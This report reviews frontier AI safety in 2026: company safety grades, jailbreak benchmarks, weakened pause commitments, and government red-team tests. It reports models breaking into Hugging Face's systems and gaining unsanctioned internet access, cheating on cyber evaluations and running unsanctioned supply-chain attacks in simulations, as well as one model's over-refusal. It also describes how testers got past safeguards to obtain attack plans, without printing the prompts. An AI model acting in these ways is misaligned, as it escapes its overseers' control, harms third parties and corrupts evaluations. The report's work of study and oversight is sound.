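No company ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model that the institute examined. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people do on a task relevant to causing harm with and without an AI model, using a separate group for each. These trials give unusually direct evidence of whether a model meets thresholds like Anthropic's, which concern how much it helps people with basic training. Anthropic had run trials on its previous model, Opus 4.6, and a laboratory trial coordinated by the Frontier Model Forum included an older version of Google's Gemini. Those results are useful, but a developer that relies on them has to assume they still apply to its newer model.

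### Whistleblowing

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, because a company's employees may be the only people who know if it breaks its own framework. These indicators cover whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and what happens to people who speak up.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, while Google DeepMind and Meta shared details of theirs through the survey. The better policies offer several ways to report a concern, including anonymous ones, and some protection against retaliation. They also cover problems specific to AI, such as violations of a safety framework or misleading statements to regulators. But even the leading companies score at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and checking that the system works.

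A company's record did not always match its policy. Reviewers found that Meta had a reasonable policy but had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company. They also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, reviewers had no policy to assess and no reports of retaliation. Some reviewers saw little to evaluate, while others pointed to the absence of reported incidents. All three companies received an F.

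### Resistance to attack

Most of the evidence about jailbreaks is in the Current Harms domain. The institute ran no attacks of its own and took its results from public benchmarks in May 2026. Four of them bear most directly on misuse:

- HarmBench, part of a Stanford benchmark suite called HELM Safety, measures jailbreak resistance on a scale from 0 to 1.
- AIR-Bench measures the share of 5,694 harmful requests that a model appropriately refuses.
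- Agent Red Teaming measures how well AI agents withstand malicious use and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.
- The refusal version of the Virology Capabilities Test asks expert-level questions that specialists think a model should refuse.

| Company and model | HarmBench (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Agent Red Teaming (lower is better) | Virology questions (lower is better) |
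|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 44.5 | 42.3 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 41.5 | 84.0 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 68.0 | 99.5 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not available | Not available | Not available | Not available |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 75.8 | 98.4 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.99 | 0.86 | Not available | 99.5 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 90.1 | 43.9 |
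| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.78 | 90.9 | 100.0 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 90.9 | 100.0 |

The institute describes the virology column as the rate at which models refuse, but includes it in an average where lower scores are better. The figures are therefore probably the percentage of questions that a model did not refuse. If so, GPT-5.5 did not refuse 84% of them, despite scoring 0.99 on HarmBench. It is unclear from the grading sheet whether the questions passed through the filters that protect OpenAI's products, so ChatGPT users might get fewer answers.

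Resistance to one kind of attack is a poor predictor of resistance to another. Grok 4.3 looks robust on HarmBench (0.91) but among the weakest on Agent Red Teaming (90.1). A fifth benchmark, TrustLLM, includes jailbreaks in a wider safety score, but seven of the eight models it covers score between 0.62 and 0.69, so it hardly separates them.

A model can also reach a high refusal rate by refusing requests it should answer. Z.ai's model had the best AIR-Bench result but scored only 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness. No other model scored below 0.75. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral also release the weights of their leading models without protection against tampering, so users can remove the refusals that AIR-Bench measured.

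Reviewers considered benchmarks weak evidence of safety, and one described passing them as "basic functionality". The institute advises readers to treat the results as a minimum. An attacker who can keep trying new methods is a harder test than a fixed set of prompts.

Bug bounties, which the institute counts under Risk Assessment, come closer to that harder test. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. Participants in both programmes must keep their findings confidential, which limits what outsiders can learn about the models' robustness. Google pays up to $20,000 for a wider range of flaws in its AI products. xAI's programme excludes the behaviour of its models, and the four companies without a safety framework have no public programme.

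#### Harms outside the benchmarks

GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on HarmBench, AIR-Bench and Agent Red Teaming, yet OpenAI got a C for Current Harms, below Anthropic's B-. The reviewers also considered OpenAI's record on privacy and military work, and lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths. Reports that Grok generated sexualised images of real people, including children, contributed heavily to xAI's F. Reviewers credited Anthropic for refusing to allow domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but criticised it over a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that link.

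The companies dispute some of this evidence or say they have dealt with the problem. OpenAI denied responsibility for a shooting in Florida after the state's attorney general said ChatGPT had advised the attacker. Google said that Character.AI, whose chatbots were the subject of several lawsuits over harm to minors, is a separate company. xAI announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but journalists found that the standalone Grok app could still make such images. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud deny American allegations that they help the Chinese military.

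### Earlier editions

The index has grown with each edition. The first, in 2024, covered six companies, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the July 2025 edition covered seven. OpenAI moved ahead of Google DeepMind in the July edition, according to the institute's announcement, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). In the December 2025 edition, safety practices were still "far short of emerging global standards", as quoted in *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Between that edition and the summer of 2026, Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C, while OpenAI slipped from C+ to C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use, so part of xAI's fall may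 come from counting incidents more fully.

### How far to trust the grades

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. The index also leaves out how well companies protect model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose enough about it. A company with excellent security and one with poor security could therefore get the same grade.

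The institute publishes the evidence and some comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how the reviewers reached their verdicts. A C could mean that all the reviewers thought a company mediocre, or that half were impressed and half appalled. SaferAI's scoring is easier to challenge because SaferAI publishes a reason for every mark. However, the institute's reviewers could recognise that xAI's numerical thresholds are not binding, which a checklist might miss.

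The Current Harms grade is especially hard to interpret because the domain covers so much. A company loses credit on one indicator for releasing weights without protection against tampering, and can gain credit on another because users can run those weights privately. Meta got a D- in this domain without a result on any of the safety benchmarks. The domain also affects the ranking, since xAI would be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud without it, judging by the published scores and the range each letter covers.

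The evidence also contains inconsistencies. The institute praises Meta for a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks, but its grading sheet describes a programme restricted to privacy and security. The institute says only OpenAI disclosed how external testing relates to internal use, but the sheet records that Meta's testers finished before broad internal use. In the same sheet, the institute credits Alibaba Cloud with detailed answers to the company survey, which Alibaba Cloud did not return. Gemini's AIR-Bench average is lower than all four category scores listed beneath it, which is impossible. None of these mistakes would overturn the ranking by itself, but the reviewers graded from these sheets.

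The institute also campaigns for the kind of regulation that it grades companies on supporting. The American Bazaar reported that when the institute released the December 2025 edition, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". The institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, according to the news list accompanying its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

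Some reviewers also have strong public views. David Krueger, for instance, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute says it chose reviewers who have expertise and no conflicts of interest, and it leaves the grading to them. An expert can also reach a harsh view by studying the evidence.

The institute's priorities probably affect how low the grades are more than which company comes first. Six of the nine companies got an F for Existential Safety, the domain closest to the institute's campaigning, and none scored above a D+. Without that domain, Anthropic would rise to a B- and OpenAI to a C+, while Google DeepMind would stay at a C, leaving the three in the same order.

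## How companies have changed or broken their commitments

A pause commitment is a pledge to stop developing or deploying a model if the required protections are missing. A company that keeps this pledge can lose its lead, so companies have a strong reason to soften it as their models approach the thresholds. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for softening their pledges, some of which now include conditions that depend on competitors.

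### Old and new wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the current wording of the company's commitments and a log of every change since 2023. OpenAI's current wording is in its *Preparedness Framework* and the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024: "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | Since February 2026: recommends protections for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
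| OpenAI | December 2023: develop a model further only if its risk, after safeguards, is "high" or lower | April 2025: have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while developing a model at the Critical level; may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps, if a model reaches a threshold before the protections are ready | February 2025: may make its adoption of the protections depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

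Anthropic changed its commitments the most. In its first policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, it promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans differ most for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including attackers backed by the most powerful states, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. It could do all of this without reaching the level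 of security it recommends.

Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report published every three to six months. In each report, it must explain why its models' benefits justify their risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, must approve the report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic also promises to "strongly consider" pausing in situations that its formal commitments do not cover.

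OpenAI's change is less obvious. Its 2023 rule explicitly required it to stop developing a model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. The 2025 rule calls for safeguards during development, so OpenAI has to stop only if it would otherwise be training without them. Google DeepMind's promise always allowed it to take "other steps" instead of stopping.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had the bluntest wording of the four. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level, meaning that the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" already made the promise depend on other companies, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack if a rival's product could also enable it. Meta published a new framework in April 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers included it in their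 criticism that July.

### Duties that depend on competitors

OpenAI's clause sets a duty but allows the company to relax it. Before doing so, OpenAI promises to confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's clause includes no such steps.

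Anthropic starts with no duty to pause and takes one on in certain situations. Two of its three commitments concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
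- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay in a close race where one competitor has weak protections, yet people worry about this situation most. Close races are also normal in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

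### The companies' reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society comes from all developers together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two careful companies each create a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year and a careless one creates a 4 in 1,000 chance. If a careful company pauses, it removes its own 1 in 1,000, but its customers and researchers may move to the careless company. If that raises the careless company's risk by more than 1 in 1,000, the pause makes the world less safe. The paused company would also lose some of its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

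Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

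Critics answer that such clauses let one careless release loosen the rules at every company, since each may relax its standards when a rival does and can truthfully point to the others. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute made a similar complaint about the companies' public support for a coordinated slowdown in 2026, saying that no company had committed to move first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the new policy a broken commitment, and that some had stopped giving any weight to developers' safety promises.

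Anthropic is right that a long pause by one careful company could raise total risk, but it says this situation "has not yet arisen". Its argument therefore supports an exception to the pause commitment in case the situation does arise, and Anthropic already had one. Earlier versions of its policy warned that it might loosen its requirements if other developers went ahead without comparable safeguards.

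The argument is also weaker for accidents inside a company. If a developer's unreleased model breaks out of a test environment, the harm comes from that developer's own research, so a pause prevents it whatever competitors do.

The critics are right that these clauses can lower standards, but a conditional promise can also raise them. If two companies each promise to match the other's protections, and each can check what the other is doing, then when one improves, the other must too. Anthropic hopes for this effect and says it depends on developers investing in demonstrations of safety that others can assess. Without such evidence, a company under commercial pressure will more readily conclude that its rivals are careless than careful.

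The companies also say they changed their commitments because early rules proved unworkable, and Anthropic's log of changes partly supports this. Its old requirement to test every three months led staff to put frequency ahead of quality. Anthropic had also promised a fixed safety buffer between a model's abilities and the danger threshold, then found that it could not determine scientifically how large the buffer should be. It revised its threshold for automated AI research twice between April and July 2026 because the threshold was so hard to define.

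These are good reasons to rewrite the tests, but not to drop the consequence of failing them. A developer can promise not to train a more dangerous model until it has a strong argument for safety, without specifying in advance what evidence the argument will use. Anthropic already recommends roughly this approach for the industry.

### Breaches and well-timed revisions

A company does not break its policy by revising it through the proper procedure, and Anthropic has always described its policy as a living document. xAI more clearly broke its commitments. It published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a finished version within three months and missed that deadline. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card, which describes how a developer tested a model, even though it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. It published the card in August.

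xAI also published its final framework that August, without some of the thresholds that had been in the draft. Releasing Grok 4 without a card was a failure that outsiders could see immediately. To notice the missing thresholds, they had to compare two versions of a document.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with privileged access. Eight days later, it applied ASL-3 protections to a model for the first time. Anthropic argues that the main danger at that level was many people getting an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. That may be correct, but because Anthropic changed the standard so soon before having to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether it understood the risk better or could not have complied with the original standard.

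Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below. It said dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so it would review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Companies have also reversed promises outside their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers that once banned military uses of their models and now seek defence partnerships.

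### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their promises to pause, and both slowed their work later in 2026. OpenAI acted first, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

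On 18 August OpenAI announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones.

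OpenAI said it was also slowing down because it had determined on 7 August that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's framework was therefore relevant to the August pause, but it is hard to argue that the framework required it. The duty to have safeguards during development applies once a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI did not confirm that Astra had reached that level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Before then, OpenAI suspected it had and acted sensibly on that suspicion. It could also have met the duty by adding safeguards without pausing. OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework.

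The new monitoring procedure comes closer to a binding pause rule than the framework does. Automated systems look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. According to Fortune (2026), if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must pause the run immediately. This rule has a trigger, a deadline and people responsible for acting on it, which the older pledges mostly lacked. However, it halts only a single run, and OpenAI can change the procedure at any time. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

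OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after first suspecting that it was at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber activity.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months.

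The case that the framework required this pause is stronger. OpenAI had by then formally placed Astra at the Critical level, and its most capable research models were presumably at least as dangerous. OpenAI therefore needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development, and a model getting onto the internet against its developer's intentions is evidence that they were inadequate. Even so, OpenAI was still writing the rules for resuming work. On 28 September, during the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

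In August, Anthropic saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's, arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to projects such as alignment, as reported by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

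Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required the delay. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company had chosen to hold itself to a higher standard. He did not claim that Anthropic had the clear lead that would have triggered the first of its competitor commitments, or say that it needed to catch up with rivals' protections. He argued that companies need to slow down, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

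These decisions weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI paused twice and Anthropic once, without waiting for competitors to agree. All three pauses were short and left other research running, so they are weak evidence about whether a company could sustain a year-long pause.

Amodei described six weeks as a very substantial delay in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much this would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities and got a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the model probably underestimates the delay slightly. Both assessments can be right, because a company that starts one training run late can lose ground to its rivals while its researchers keep improving the methods for the next.

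The forecasters expect more from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that legislation set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days. Under the same forecasting model, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

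All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the group favours pausing AI research as soon as possible. Olle Häggström, another supporter of a full stop, dismissed the 14-day offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compared it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

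## Government tests of safeguards in Britain and the United States

Governments can have their own staff attack AI models to test safeguards, rather than rely on companies' claims. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs such tests with developers' cooperation and measures how long its experts take to succeed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested models covertly in spring 2026 by posing as ordinary customers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared how often Chinese and American models respond to jailbreak prompts.

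### Expert time as a measure

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading AI systems. To test safeguards, red-teamers pose as attackers and try to get answers that violate the developer's policies. They look for a universal jailbreak, which UK AISI defines as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests for a given model. UK AISI measures how much expert time they need to find one.

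The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail test would be of little use to it. Measuring the time needed to break a model's safeguards still distinguishes a model that takes minutes from one that takes a working day. FAR.AI instead estimates the effort in dollars.

The result also depends on how the institute defines success, for which it uses two standards. When it compares developers, types of request and types of access, a jailbreak must extract prohibited information that is roughly as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. In its best-known comparison, described below, the jailbreak had to make the model comply at a high rate with requests the developer had trained it to refuse. The second standard is easier to meet because a model can comply and still give a wrong answer. UK AISI warns that compliance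 may not indicate risk, both for this reason and because a novice may be unable to use even a correct answer.

Other work by the institute suggests that novices can use some of these answers. It asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible version as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If, hypothetically, one in ten people succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would succeed with a model. Feasible instructions are still far from a finished weapon, but the study shows that safeguards in biology restrict help that novices can use.

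### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute's best-known result compares how long expert red-teamers took to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The first took 10 minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the red-teamers had to develop a new universal jailbreak. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

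The institute credits the layers of protection that several companies had added. OpenAI had trained its models to reason about safety rules before answering, and Anthropic had added filters that check conversations as they happen. Companies were also working harder to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

The 40-fold figure is good evidence that a determined developer can make jailbreaking much harder, but weaker evidence of a trend. It rests on a single measured time for each of two systems, so there is no way to tell how much the times would vary with another expert or a second attempt. UK AISI doesn't name the systems or say whether the same company made both. It also found large differences between recent models from different developers, so some of the 40-fold difference may come from comparing a careless company with a careful one.

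The ten-minute result also reflects what attackers already knew. Fixing one publicly known weakness can force the next attacker to start from scratch, which might add hours to the measured time even if the model has no other new protection. That improvement is real, but it lasts only until someone publishes another working jailbreak.

Seven hours is also only one day's work for one specialist, which would stop a curious teenager but not a well-funded group. Expert time measures how long it takes to discover a jailbreak, but anyone who receives a finished one can use it until the developer notices and fixes the problem. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing safeguards, and can't show by itself that a safeguard is strong enough.

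### Where safeguards remain weak

Safeguards seem to have improved rapidly or hardly at all, depending on which systems and requests the testers choose. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while specialists needed many hours to jailbreak others.

Even within one model, safeguards work better against some types of request than others. The red-teamers often found it much easier to get help with other kinds of misuse than with biological misuse. Companies build some filters for a single subject, and these don't cover other subjects. Some subjects are also harder to protect without blocking legitimate users. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but many security professionals need to know how an attack on a network works. Even within a subject, models answered some malicious requests without any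 jailbreak.

Open-weight models were among the easiest to break, taking about as long as the less well-defended closed systems. Their developers also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues consider filtering the training data a promising remedy. UK AISI saw early evidence in favour of it but finds it unclear how precise or effective it would be in practice. Developers of closed models can also weaken their protection by letting customers retrain a model or use it without some of its safeguards.

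Models' capability was only weakly related to how well they resisted attack, although more capable models might be expected to be better at recognising harmful requests. The institute tested this with attacks collected in a public competition, on which it wrote a paper with Gray Swan. It compared the average success rate of those attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in GPQA score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates.

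UK AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying its defences. AISI has worked with the developers on these defences, so its judgement deserves some weight. However, the report gives no figures for that effort, so readers can't check how it relates to robustness, as they can for capability.

The institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly, so eventually someone will release one without good protection. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still create an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and malicious users getting cheap access to it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. The report cites outside estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed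 ones. If the same gap applies to dangerous abilities, the buffer may be no longer than that, even if an expert needs many hours to jailbreak the best closed model.

### The institute's work in 2026

The systems in the 40-fold comparison are old by late-2026 standards, so the figure can't be applied to current models. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes expert time harder to interpret, because it doesn't include the computing power or the number of attempts an automated search uses.

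The institute's red team then turned much of its attention to AI agents that act against their developers' wishes. In July it described how it tests the monitors that leading AI companies run internally, and reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack compromises software or services the target relies on.) In November it published a case study showing that testers can get misleading results about a monitor, depending on which attack strategy they simulate.

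A monitor of this kind has to catch the model itself misbehaving, even when no user has asked for anything harmful. The time an expert needs to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't show how well such a monitor works. After the incidents of 2026, testing these monitors may be more urgent than testing jailbreak resistance, but the results don't update the earlier figures on misuse.

### GAO's covert tests

UK AISI's red-teamers are specialists who work with the developers, while GAO wanted to know what someone with an ordinary account could get. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used AI platforms as of April 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the study, and GAO released it publicly on 18 November 2026.

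After talking to experts, the investigators chose two scenarios, one in which an attacker builds an explosive device to cause mass casualties and another in which an attacker damages the electrical grid to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled each platform with a letter so readers would not know which company's product produced which plan.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators invented personas who seemed to know little about AI. They started with free accounts and later paid for subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. Their prepared prompts, which came from published research and standards bodies, failed on all four platforms. The investigators succeeded only after departing from those prompts. They had agreed to end each test when the platform produced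 potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

Each platform gave them what they needed in under 12 hours:

| Platform | Scenario | Proposed target | Proposed timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Explosive device | A specific hotel | Exact date and time |
| B | Explosive device | A specific convention centre | Exact date and time |
| C | Electrical grid | Specific substations | None |
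| D | Electrical grid | Specific substations | A season of the year |

All four platforms' safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. GAO got past them with what it calls common techniques, which it did not publish. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and the investigators couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or a malfunction. A real attacker would have read the answers before the suspension or deletions.

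#### What counted as feasible

According to Brinsa, GAO calls information "feasible" or "viable" if someone who used it to plan an attack would probably be able to carry out the plan. The attack doesn't have to succeed, since success also depends on things like traffic, weather and the police.

The investigators checked the plans without carrying them out, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad and a specialist from an association of electric companies, and did their own research and surveillance. They also looked for the suggested materials in shops and visited some of the proposed locations. They built no device and could not verify every step because of the danger and time involved.

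Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that the visits revealed mistakes. One platform had put roads in the wrong place, and high walls at another site would have made the targets difficult to see. Someone scouting the location could notice and correct such errors, so they do not undermine the finding much. But investigators and experts judged only a plan on paper when they called it "feasible".

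The investigators also found that the platforms had supplied no new information. According to GAO, the danger is that the platforms assembled existing information into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That time saving is plausible, but the tests did not measure it, because all four used an AI platform and nobody planned the same attacks without one.

#### How far the results go

ABC News reports that the investigators tested each platform only once. One successful attempt is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, so the small sample does not weaken the central finding, but it is too small to estimate how often the safeguards fail. Even a platform that would fail only 5% of such tests could have failed its single test.

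The four tests are more informative together. If every platform's safeguards had the same chance of failing, and that chance were below about 47%, all four would fail less than 5% of the time. The results therefore suggest that persistent users could get past the safeguards on products like these fairly often, but do not show that they always would.

Readers also can't use the tests to rank the companies. Even if the results weren't labelled with anonymous letters, ChatGPT and Claude might have faced different scenarios, one easier than the other. The "under 12 hours" figure isn't comparable with UK AISI's seven hours either, because the British experts were looking for a jailbreak that would work across many requests about biology, while the American investigators stopped once they had enough for one attack. GAO adds that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and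 the investigators who played novices may not have been novices themselves.

The scenarios also fall outside the area where companies have built their strongest defences. For instance, the filters that Anthropic promises in its rule on chemical and biological weapons are not meant for conventional explosives. Protection in biology could therefore be much better than the covert tests suggest. The tests are consistent with UK AISI's finding that safeguards are often weaker in other areas, and show that those areas include attacks that could kill many people.

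#### The companies' replies

All four companies told the investigators that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system and said it took the finding seriously, but Mascaro reports that it could not verify the results.

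ABC News reports that the investigators shared their findings with companies that asked for them but withheld details from the public to prevent misuse. This secrecy is sensible, but it leaves the public unable to check whether the companies have fixed the problem. Repeating the tests later on the same scenarios would show that better than any of the companies' replies.

OpenAI gave the most specific reply. Brinsa reports that it reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. SaferAI's researchers had given a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of a measurable standard. ChatGPT could meet such a standard if it counted individual responses, but not if it counted whole tests, because ChatGPT failed the only one it took. Either those three responses contained the crucial information, or OpenAI and the investigators disagree about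 which answers are harmful. A company that sets a numerical threshold has to specify what it is counting, because an attacker needs only a few useful answers.

### CAISI's comparison of Chinese and American models

GovConExec, a trade publication for government contractors, reports that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious jailbreak prompts, while the American models responded to 8%. DeepSeek's agents were also 12 times more likely to be hijacked, meaning that an attacker got them to follow malicious instructions instead of the user's. In the test environments, hijacked agents often sent phishing emails or leaked login details.

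Comparing models on known jailbreaks shows which developers have dealt with attacks already in circulation. This is a minimal test, and a model that responds to 94% of such prompts has almost no protection against a user who can copy a jailbreak from the internet. The choice of prompts or a few disputed answers cannot explain a gap as large as that between 94% and 8%.

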